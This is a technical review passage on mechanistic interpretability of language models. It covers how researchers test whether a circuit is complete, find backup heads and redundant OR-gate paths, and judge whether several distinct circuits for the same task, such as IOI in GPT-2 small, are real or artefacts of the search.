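The choice between nodes and edges can matter even more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The search selected individual edges, and repeated searches returned different circuits that worked about equally well. They tested each circuit once with only the selected edges, and once with every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. Many unselected edges were evidently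 necessary, and a test that keeps whole components would have hidden this.

Normalised scores can also give strange results on single prompts. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for circuits behind a model's answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It scores an answer by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one question, the model scored −0.04 normally and −0.16 on a corrupted version of the question, while the circuit scored 0.10. Dividing the circuit's improvement over the corrupted score by the model's improvement gives a faithfulness of 2.15. The circuit seems to recover more than twice the model's performance, mainly because the model's improvement was so small. The removal ratio divides by a difference of the same kind, so it has the same weakness.

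Wu and Barez propose a score that can't leave the range from 0 to 1:

1 − |full score − circuit score| ÷ |full score − corrupted score|, or 0 if this is negative

The circuit in the example gets 0 because it is further from the full model than the corrupted run is. Assigning 0 in such cases prevents extreme values from dominating an average, but it gives the same score to a circuit that narrowly misses the range and one that misses it by a wide margin.

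Finally, all these scores depend on how many components the circuit contains. Researchers often test circuits of increasing size and average the results, giving equal weight to equal increases in size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that this makes growth from 1% to 2% of the components count as much as growth from 50% to 51%, by which point nearly any method has recovered the behaviour, so they give more weight to small circuits. This favours compact explanations, which are easier to understand, but if a behaviour depends on many components, its circuit will get a worse score even if it includes them all.

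## How to look for the parts a circuit has left out

Researchers can find parts that a circuit omits by damaging the circuit and the full model in the same way and looking for differences in how they respond. They can't test every combination of heads or edges, since the 26-head IOI circuit alone has about 67 million subsets, and GPT-2 small's edges form about as many pairs. So they either sample the subsets or choose one condition, such as the absence of the name movers, and test each part once under it.

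*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test of this kind that takes little compute. The study splits a model's weights into many small subcomponents, only some of which are active on a given input. Training favors explanations with few active subcomponents, so it will tend to switch off redundant ones. To check for such omissions, the researchers ablate each active subcomponent twice, once in the full model and once with only the active subcomponents running. If the ablation does more damage in the second case, something outside the circuit was probably compensating for the loss in the full model. The test flagged many omissions in a toy model built to contain redundant mechanisms. It found no sign of gaps in a decomposition for numpy and pandas, two Python libraries, but some preliminary signs in one for CSS, the styling language of web pages.

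This test is the IOI study's completeness test with K limited to one member at a time, so a 26-head circuit needs only 26 comparisons. In the model whose score is A1 and (A2 or A3), it would show that the circuit {A1, A2} is incomplete, even though that circuit passes both the faithfulness test and the removal test. But if a circuit already contained two copies of a mechanism, the test would miss a third, because the third copy makes a difference only when both of the others are removed. When the test does show that something is missing, it doesn't identify the missing part.

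### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* which parts an ordinary search will miss. They treat a component B and the components that feed it, say A1 and A2, as a logic gate. In an AND gate, B works only if it receives both signals. In an OR gate, either signal is enough. In an ADDER gate, each signal contributes its own share.

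Researchers can search for these connections in two directions. Noising ablates one part during a run on the normal prompt, usually by replacing its output with the output it gives on a corrupted prompt, such as an IOI sentence with a different name. Denoising starts from a run on the corrupted prompt and restores one part's normal output. In both cases, the part counts as important if the model's answer changes. The table gives B's output before and after each intervention on A1, for an ADDER gate where A1 adds 1 and A2 adds 1.5.

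| Gate | Noising: corrupt only A1 | Denoising: restore only A1 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 → 1.5 | 0 → 1 |

Noising A1 misses the OR gate because A2 can still produce the output. Denoising A1 misses the AND gate because restoring A1 has no effect without A2. Makou and colleagues credit this observation to a 2024 guide by Heimersheim and Nanda. Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss interchangeable parts.

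How much of an OR gate a noising search misses depends on the search method. ACDC, a greedy method, goes through the edges in order and permanently deletes each one that seems not to matter. At an OR gate it deletes the first branch, which makes the second essential, so it keeps the second. EdgePruning, which learns a mask over all the edges at once, also keeps one branch, because a second would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. Which branch survives depends on the search order in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in EdgePruning. EAP can miss both branches because it estimates each edge's effect from gradients while all the other edges stay on.

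Chen and colleagues propose running both searches and combining the results. Their version of ACDC adds an edge's noising and denoising effects and deletes the edge only if the sum is small. Their version of EAP adds the two gradient estimates, and their version of EdgePruning trains a mask for each direction and averages them. Comparing the two searches also sorts the edges by gate type. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. If one search returns many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group, so the researchers made both searches return the same number of edges.

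They tested the method on GPT-2 small with IOI and two other tasks, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. This improvement is partly built into the method, because a denoising search looks for a set of edges that keeps the corrupted answer in place even when everything else is back to normal, which is the same as testing whether removing those edges from a normal run destroys the behaviour.

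Repeated searches provide more independent evidence. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, the combined method reduced the average disagreement by about 90 edges with EdgePruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with EAP. Averaging two masks would make EdgePruning's results somewhat steadier anyway, but ACDC also became more consistent, and it doesn't average masks.

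The combined circuits were no more faithful than the noising circuits on average, although they improved clearly with EAP. The gate analysis predicts this, because one branch of an OR gate is enough for the circuit to reproduce the model's answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones. Anyone who judges circuits by faithfulness alone will see little reason to do the extra search.

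The gates they found on IOI look like redundancy. Edges entering an OR gate came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while edges entering an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. But the proportions depended on the search method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of edges of each type, while EdgePruning found far more ADDER edges, so we can't use these counts to determine how much of GPT-2 small is redundant.

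Denoising is also better suited to finding active copies than dormant backups. It restores a component's output from the normal run, so it doesn't help when a backup's normal output was close to zero. It could still find a backup that always sends its signal, even if a later component doesn't use that signal while the main one is present. To find a backup that changes its own output, researchers have to remove the main component and let the outputs of the other components change in response.

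### Removing the main heads first

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation for this purpose. The analyst begins by supplying a primary set of components already known to matter. For IOI, this is the three name movers, which leaves 141 heads as possible backups. The method then scores each candidate in three steps:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure how far the output moves.
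2. Ablate the name movers, then ablate the candidate as well, and measure how much further the output moves.
3. Subtract the first measurement from the second.

growth = candidate's effect without the primary heads − candidate's effect in the intact model

The measure of an ablation's effect covers the whole vocabulary, so the analyst doesn't have to specify the right answer. Ablation changes every token's logit, and the effect is the variance of these changes, weighted by the probability that the intact model gave each token.

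A small example shows why the second measurement is necessary. Let a model's output be

q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 while the primary component is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is a backup's signal, normally 1. An irrelevant head n does not appear in the formula at all. In the intact model, q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating either the backup or n has no effect, and the gradient is zero for both. Once the primary component is gone, the output equals b. Ablating the backup now lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still does nothing.

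The method takes little compute because it removes all the primary heads at once. The resulting change in a candidate's effect on the logits is exactly the sum of its interactions with every combination of those heads, so the analyst doesn't need to test the combinations separately. However, interactions in opposite directions can cancel. Scoring all 141 candidates takes 283 runs through the test sentences, plus the normal run. This took under six seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 small, and about six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

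Gong and colleagues tested whether conditional co-ablation ranks the eight known backup name movers above the other heads. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best of the standard importance scores computed on the intact model reached 0.665, and ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed reached 0.758. However, only four of the top eight heads under conditional co-ablation were known backups. A high AUC still allows many mistakes at the top of the list when only eight of 141 candidates are correct.

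Backups are also easier to find in the intact model than the comparison with 0.665 suggests. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers from sentence to sentence. This method reached 0.93 without ablation. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name reached 0.96. The proof that backups can be invisible applies only to perfectly dormant ones and to measurements of one component at a time. Real backups are somewhat active, and researchers who know what the main heads do can look for others that behave like them.

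A control with the wrong primary set gives good evidence that the method responds to a specific relationship between heads. From 5,000 random groups of three heads, the researchers selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far their removal moved the output. When they used these groups as the primary set, the AUC for the known backups fell to about 0.40, so removing any three heads that do similar damage is not enough to identify the backups. An analyst who picks the wrong primary set will therefore get a useless ranking, though partial knowledge is often enough. Using a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74.

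### How much of the gap the new heads close

The IOI sentences in this study come from one template and give an average logit difference of 2.57, compared with 3.56 in the original IOI study, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. Zero-ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose by about 1.1, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose by slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. A list of the documented backups would therefore miss about half of the heads' response. Some of that missing half probably comes from the negative name movers opposing the correct name less strongly.

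The backups also responded gradually. As the researchers scaled the name movers' output down in four equal steps, the average size of the backups' output rose to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its normal value. This agrees with the linear compensation that Ahmad and colleagues found.

Gong and colleagues started with a circuit that lacked the backup heads and added eight heads chosen in various ways. To test whether the added heads completed the circuit, they removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared how far the logit difference fell in each. They call the difference between the two falls incompleteness. In a second test, they removed the name movers and the eight chosen heads from the full model, then compared the logit difference with its value after removing the name movers and the eight documented backups.

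| Heads added | Incompleteness | Distance from removing the documented backups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.474 | – |
| Eight random heads | 0.499 | 1.24 |
| Eight with the most growth | 0.236 | 0.99 |
| Eight with the largest effect after removal | 0.181 | 1.71 |

Conditional co-ablation halved the gap, and its circuit did better than the documented IOI circuit, which scored 0.300. But the rival method in the last row narrowed the gap further, using heads that resemble the backups less than random heads do. A circuit can therefore reproduce the size of the model's response while containing the wrong parts. By this measure, the heads with the most growth are only moderately closer to the backups than random heads are, and 0.99 is a large distance when the whole logit difference is 2.57.

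The researchers also checked whether the eight chosen heads help maintain the behaviour. After removing the name movers, they held the chosen heads at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads and 0.57 when they held the documented backups. The chosen heads therefore compensate for some of the loss, even though half of them are not on the original list.

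The evidence beyond the name movers is weaker. Gong and colleagues used four different primary sets in GPT-2 small and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. Heads with more growth tended to contribute more in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only +0.123 (1 is perfect agreement).

They then tried eight other models, from six families, on repeated sequences of random tokens. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In all eight models, removing ten further heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random ones. Averaged over families, the damage was 6.70 times as large, though this falls to 3.55 without one extreme result from Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing heads with a gradient method on the intact models gave a ratio of 6.86, so conditional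 co-ablation had no overall advantage. Removing any important heads would also do more damage than removing random ones, whether or not they act as backups, so the test shows that the procedure runs on larger models and picks heads that matter, but not that those heads were dormant.

### Searching again after removing the circuit

Conditional co-ablation requires researchers to know the main components, but not the whole circuit. Researchers who know the whole circuit can delete it and rerun the original search on what is left. A second circuit that performs the task would be direct evidence of redundancy.

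*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* looked for a second circuit for the distinction between living and non-living things. It used pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or event. In each of four models, the study removed the smallest circuit it had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, then searched the remaining edges. The best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.001 in every model. When the study removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best new circuits reached no more than 0.06.

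Those 20 edges are unusually important. When the study removed other groups of 20 from the 200 highest-ranked edges, at least 58% of the behaviour survived every time. This is evidence that these models don't have enough alternative routes to make every small set of connections dispensable.

It is much weaker evidence that the models have no backups. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP block, and later parts of the network may depend on what that block produces. Cutting that connection could disable both the main route and its backup, just as removing A1 disables both A2 and A3 in the example above. The new search was also unlikely to succeed because it could use only the edges left after the first 20 were removed, and the model had already scored below 0.06 with all of those remaining edges. The study notes that its search could have missed a backup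 spread over many edges. A more informative test would leave the shared early connections in place, remove the later part of the circuit, and check whether another route takes over.

### When the missing part is a long tail

A search can also miss parts of a circuit because the behaviour depends on many small contributions. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models learn invented labels from examples in a prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints. The model then has to label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, heads in the middle layers record each example sentence's type at the label that follows it. About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers then find the examples whose type matches the new sentence and copy their label. About two dozen other heads, called "brake" heads, make the most recent label less likely.

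Gao and Gao tested a circuit of 79 named heads by replacing the outputs of all the other heads with their outputs on a similar prompt. They scored the model by the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Subtracting the changes they report from the intact scores gives these results for two pairs of labels:

| Heads left running | Score with foo/bar | Score with zorp/quil |
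|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| About 79 random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |

The reported figure of about 60% of the score kept by the 79 heads is right for zorp/quil, but the figure for foo/bar is closer to half. The additional 110 heads came from a different experiment, in which the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food". Many more heads helped copy or oppose these words. The same heads attend to similar places when the labels are foo and bar, but removing any one of them then has little effect. Changing the inputs therefore uncovered parts that a search on the original prompts had missed. Gao and Gao had predicted at most ten new heads in the last eight layers, but they found 37.

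With 189 heads, the circuit no longer falls short of the model, and Gao and Gao call it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But it now overshoots the model by a wide margin, because the heads it still omits mostly counteract the ones it includes. The gap from the full model, counted in either direction, grew from 0.28 to 0.89 for foo/bar and from 0.47 to 1.26 for zorp/quil. The larger circuit contains enough to do the task, but it matches the model less closely than the smaller one did.

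Removing one reader lowers the score by at most 0.09, while removing 20 together lowers it by 0.74. Removing 20 random heads causes no loss. To test whether the readers are interchangeable copies, Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 and amplified the other three. The removal lowered the score by 0.89 for rare labels, and multiplying the three heads' output by four recovered only about half of that loss. Multiplying it by eight made things worse. The missing heads evidently supplied information that the others lacked, so a complete account of this behaviour may have to be long.

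Searches that test one head at a time work poorly in such cases. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao removed each of 288 upper-layer heads in turn, and 271 of them changed the score by no more than 0.03. But removing the 24 heads ranked as the strongest brakes on the score together raised it by 1.90 on new prompts, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. The individual effects were too small to stand out but reliable enough to rank the heads.

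### What a completeness report should state

Since no search covers every possibility, a claim that a circuit is complete means little without an account of how researchers looked for gaps. The report should state at least the following:

- **Measure.** Two studies of the IOI circuit both report "incompleteness", but Gong and colleagues' 0.474 is the gap for one chosen ablation, while Wang and colleagues' 3.09 is the largest gap from a search over many. The report should give the formula, and it should give the raw difference next to any percentage so that readers can recognise an overshoot.
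- **Ablation.** This includes the prompts that supply the replacement values. In an early version of their test, Gao and Gao mixed prompts with different pairs of labels, and this shifted some results by up to 1, about as much as the effects they were measuring.
- **Units.** The report should say whether it counts heads, neurons or edges, and which parts stayed switched on. Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the final token and left the late MLP blocks running. Their test therefore covers how the model reads the stored examples, but not how it stores them.
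- **Inputs.** The animacy study kept only the pairs that a model got right, which was 45–50% of them, so its circuits say nothing about the model's failures. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average over all the examples of a task and return one circuit, without checking whether the model handles all the examples in the same way.
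- **Search effort.** Readers need to know how many sets the researchers tried, how they chose them and how large the worst gap was. If ten random sets show no gap, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of such sets would show one. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 sets.
- **Random control.** The comparison should use random sets of the same size from the same layers. When Gao and Gao took their replacement values from ordinary text, their named heads scored −0.79 on rare labels, and the circuit seemed to have failed completely. But a random set scored −0.83, and keeping no heads at all gave −0.82. The replacement values had disrupted the model so badly that the test could not tell a good circuit from a bad one.

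## Whether one behaviour can have many complete circuits

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues argue that a model often has several circuits for the same task. They found pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small that share few edges. Each circuit performs the task by itself, and removing either one reduces the model's performance to chance. They believe that these circuits are all active while the model runs normally, unlike backups and the Hydra effect, which appear only after damage. If they are right, even a complete and accurate account of one circuit would describe only one of the ways in which the model does the task.

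### Searching for a second circuit

The search builds on DiscoGP, a method from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024). DiscoGP gives every edge an adjustable keep-or-drop setting and trains all the settings together, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Dropped edges carry zeros. Once they have one circuit, Chen and colleagues search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The second search minimises

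fidelity loss + λ_s × size + λ_c × completeness loss + λ_o × overlap

The fidelity loss is low when the circuit alone gives the right answers, and the completeness loss is low when the rest of the model can't give them without the circuit. The overlap term is the sum of the probabilities of keeping each edge of the earlier circuit, divided by the total number of edges. Each λ sets the weight of its term.

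These are the two circuits for IOI:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here is the share of sentences in which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. Two searches without the penalty, differing only in their random seeds, found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other sets of grammar and programming prompts, the penalised pairs overlapped by 5–11%.

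Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% edge overlap as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%, so the real circuits share about twice as many edges as expected by chance, despite a penalty designed to keep them apart. Their overlap rises to 64% when one counts heads and MLP blocks instead of edges. DiscoGP's training also doesn't require every edge to lie on a route from input to output. The overlap figures include any edges that don't, which can make two circuits look different without affecting how either one processes a sentence.

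Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times. The resulting circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. They conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. But appearing in all 20 circuits is a strict requirement. An edge with a 90% chance of being kept in each search would meet it only 12% of the time. Twenty random circuits of the same average size would almost certainly share no edges, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice the 7,382 that the real circuits covered. The 11 edges that every search found also score over 90% on their own, so they look rather like a common core.

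Other methods also return different circuits for the same task. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer, it produced IOI circuits averaging 353 edges, 174 of which appeared in every circuit. EAP's circuits changed when they changed only the names in the sentences.

### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 edges for the smallest set that still worked and found three that get 86.7% of the IOI sentences right. The first runs from the input to the first MLP block, the second from that block to the value input of head 10.7, and the third from the head to the output. A head's value input determines what it copies, and its query and key inputs determine where it attends.

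The wiring suggests how such a small circuit could do the task. Wang and colleagues classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. With its query and key edges switched off, the head has no information to distinguish one position from another, so it should attend to all of them equally. "John" occurs twice in the example sentence and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. In the intact model, the same head makes the right name less likely, so if this reading is correct, the three edges solve IOI by a method that the model itself doesn't use.

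Removing the three edges from the circuits found earlier cut average accuracy to 52.3%. Searches that excluded these edges never found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy when run on all the sentences together. They succeeded only when Chen and colleagues split the sentences by the order of the names and searched each half separately. Chen and colleagues conclude that the core is not essential once one accounts for the task's structure.

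However, splitting the sentences makes the task easier. The right name always comes first in one half and second in the other, so a circuit for one half can copy the name from a fixed position without working out which name occurs twice. The experiment shows that other edges can handle each half, but not that they can do IOI.

### Why removing one circuit disables the other

Removing circuit A from the model leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges, or 93%. B gets every sentence right by itself, but the model without A gets only 46% right. If B produced the answer independently of A, it should still work when A is removed.

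The 96 shared edges may be the reason. In the full model, removing any one of the three core edges leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. A and B probably both contain the core, since circuits without it do so badly on the full task. Removing A would then remove the core from B too, and the remaining 93% of B's edges might be useless without it. The earlier example whose score was A1 and (A2 or A3) has this structure, because the circuits {A1, A2} and {A1, A3} both need A1.

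Missing edges can't be the whole explanation, though. A model that had only lost the relevant information would be right about half the time. This one is right in only 31% of the sentences, so the remaining edges must be pushing it towards the wrong name. Without A, the model still has about 30,000 edges that were switched off when B ran alone, and these can oppose B's output and change the inputs to B's components.

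Interference alone could produce this puzzle, even without shared edges. Suppose A and B each add 3 to the correct name's margin, and the rest of the model subtracts 4. The model answers correctly whenever the total is positive.

| What runs | Margin |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2 |
| A alone | 3 |
| B alone | 3 |
| Everything except A | −1 |
| Everything except B | −1 |

Each circuit works on its own, but neither can substitute for the other. Removing either one ruins the model's performance, because the model needs both to outweigh its other components.

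The core's three edges form a chain, so removing any one of them already breaks the route through head 10.7, yet accuracy hardly changes. The large drop after a second removal must therefore have a cause other than breaking this route, and it isn't clear what that is.

Two further experiments would help to separate the explanations. The first would run B's 1,193 unshared edges alone. If they fail, B depends on the edges it shares with A. The second would remove only A's 1,062 unshared edges from the full model, leaving all of B in place. If the model still fails, the other edges are interfering with B, or B was never enough to outweigh them.

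Whatever the explanation, these results weaken complement removal as a test of completeness. Circuit A passes the test even though it omits 1,193 edges of circuit B, which also passes. Either those edges contribute to the answer in the intact model and A is incomplete, or they don't and most of B plays no part in how the model normally does the task. The search also optimised both circuits to pass, using a completeness loss that favours edges whose removal ruins the model's performance. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the search found everything relevant.

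### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose a model has five edges that add fixed amounts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the output. The first and fourth edges together add 5, and so do the second and third. In larger models, there can be more possible circuits than noticeably different outputs, in which case some circuits must give nearly the same output.

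To make this precise, the proof divides the space of possible outputs into cells of width δ. There are at most

(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

cells, where s is the number of edges in a circuit, B is the largest effect of any edge, D is the number of output values over all the test prompts, and the brackets mean rounding up. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall in the same cell. If the model also prefers the right answer by a wide enough margin, a small change in the logits can't alter its choice.

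The small example shows a gap in this argument. The two pairs of edges each give an output of 5, but the full model's output is 15. The counting step proves that two circuits have nearly the same output, but not that their output is close to the model's. The proof fills this gap by assuming that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's, which is much of what it needs to show. It also leaves out normalisation and assumes that an edge's effect stays nearly fixed when most of the other edges are removed.

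The guarantee is weaker still if the two circuits must overlap little. For GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, the proof guarantees a pair of 1,158-edge circuits with an overlap of 4.1% or less only if there are at most about 40 test prompts. That calculation assumes one output value per prompt and two cells per value. With 100 cells per value, the limit falls to six prompts. Such pairs may well exist for larger test sets, but the counting argument doesn't prove it.

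### Counting every circuit in a small network

In very small networks, researchers can test every circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit separately and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activity, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit.

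Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as a network's hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though adding gates beyond four made no clear difference. The researchers had expected a reduction because a network trained on more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so counts from networks trained on only one may exaggerate the problem. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

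Not all of these circuits are competing explanations. The test accepted any circuit that gave the right answers, so adding a harmless neuron to a perfect circuit could produce a second one. The test also ran each circuit in isolation, where a neuron may behave differently than it does in the whole network. The large counts therefore show that the usual tests rule out few explanations, but not that the network runs thousands of mechanisms. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues ask why one should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

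### Circuits that the model does not use

A search that trains a mask could assemble a working circuit from parts that the intact model never combines in that way. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) tests this possibility for the pruning method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. That method trains a mask to minimise a combination of task loss and the number of nodes kept, without comparing the circuit's internal activity with the model's.

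The post first pruned a small model to about 10 nodes that could choose "he" or "she" after a sentence opening with a male or female name. It then replaced the right answers with nonsense, requiring "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. A circuit of about 30 nodes achieved more than 95% accuracy, although the original model had learned no such rule. A trained mask can therefore create a behaviour as well as isolate one. The nonsense circuit had to be about three times as large, which is somewhat reassuring. A similar control would help to interpret the IOI circuits by showing how many edges a search needs for a task that GPT-2 small doesn't do.

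Pruning also changed how components worked. One head attended strongly to the name in the original model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit, which still worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. Head 10.7 may work similarly in the three-edge IOI circuit. Another node responded positively to male names in the original model but negatively to female names in the circuit.

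Repeated searches even found circuits that behave differently on new sentences. The author gave the model sentences with two names of opposite genders and trained masks to find circuits that choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached a low loss. These circuits were then tested on sentences in which both names had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero. They had apparently learned to pick the pronoun that didn't match the second name.

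Circuits that agree on the training sentences but disagree on new ones can't all predict what the model will do. This matters even on the pragmatic view that Méloux and colleagues describe, which accepts any explanation that helps people predict and control the model.

The post's evidence comes from small models with sparse weights. Its author suspects that mean ablation would have produced more faithful but much larger circuits than zero ablation did. Chen and colleagues also trained masks under zero ablation, so the concern applies to their IOI circuits too. Testing whether those circuits misrepresent GPT-2 small requires comparing their internal activity with the intact model's.

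*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a similar problem that can arise when researchers trace circuits by substituting learned replacements for a model's MLP blocks. In a toy model whose true computation was known, the replacements could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour. Researchers who relied on such a tool could mistake one deep mechanism for several shallow paths.

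### Matching more than the right answer

How much two circuits overlap also depends on what the search asks them to reproduce. In its usual form, EdgePruning, from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), looks for a circuit that matches the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues compared this with a version that only has to favour the right answer:

| Task | What the circuit must match | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in every run | Average edges per circuit |
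|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Right answer | 0.064 | 35 | 320 |
| IOI | Whole distribution | 0.340 | 226 | 499 |
| Docstring | Right answer | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 |
| Docstring | Whole distribution | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 |

The circuits that match the whole distribution agree much more from run to run. Chen and colleagues think this stability is misleading because it comes from edges that preserve the model's general output instead of doing the task. They may be partly right, since a circuit that matches the whole distribution must also predict that a name comes next, which has nothing to do with choosing between "Mary" and "John".

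But the narrower target is also easier to meet by accident. A circuit gets perfect accuracy if it puts the right name slightly ahead in every sentence, even if its margin is a tiny fraction of the model's. Matching the whole distribution rules out many such circuits. To find out which explanation matters more, we could test whether the more similar circuits also predict the model's behaviour better on new kinds of sentences.

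EdgePruning perfectly recovered the known circuits in two transformers compiled from written programs, so training a mask can find the right circuit in a model built around a known algorithm. This is weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary trained models, which may contain more unused components that the mask could combine into an alternative circuit.

### Different edges, one mechanism

Two circuits with different edges may also be versions of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five Pythia models, using rare tokens in some prompts and common ones in others. The average overlap between circuits from the same model ranged from about 37% to 79% across the models. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. Circuits for tokens of similar frequency overlapped slightly more than other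 pairs did, which could suggest that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

The researchers found no reliable evidence of such a difference. Edges that appeared only in circuits for one frequency range kept 81–97% of their benefit in the other ranges. Edges shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest. When the researchers exchanged internal states between prompts with rare and common tokens, the states were interchangeable. As a control, they tested their methods on small transformers that used different components to copy from the prompt and to recall a memorised answer. The methods detected that difference, so the failure to find one in the Pythia models is informative.

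The Pythia study shows that different edges are not enough to establish two mechanisms. It doesn't show that Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B are one mechanism, because the Pythia circuits overlap much more than A and B do. Chen and colleagues point out that A and B distribute their edges differently across the layers, but the edges would also differ if the same head supplied the same information through an MLP block in layer 5 in one circuit and in layer 7 in the other. This could easily happen, since A and B share many components.

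### One circuit, several mechanisms

A single circuit can also contain several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this in Llama 3.1 8B with two tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. A circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found in a single search on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Someone who saw only this last result might think the model did both tasks in the same way.

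Something similar can happen within a single task. The study used variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, to test whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 comparisons, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Four of those 7 were IOI comparisons, with at least one in each of the three models tested. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one variant may need everything the other needs and more. The case for two mechanisms is stronger when neither circuit transfers.

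Averaging over different kinds of sentences could therefore explain why searching each name order separately gave different results from searching both together. It doesn't explain circuits A and B, which each handle all the sentences. If GPT-2 small uses two mechanisms for IOI, A and B would each need some version of both, or a shortcut that works for every sentence.

The study also tried to separate mechanisms automatically by grouping examples according to which edges seemed to matter for each. In all seven clear cases, the two variants fell into largely separate groups. In the other comparisons, the circuits from these groups were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups, so the method may miss subtler differences.

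Li and Subramani provide another reason not to count mechanisms by comparing lists of parts. They used two methods to find circuits made up of heads and MLP blocks, and the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

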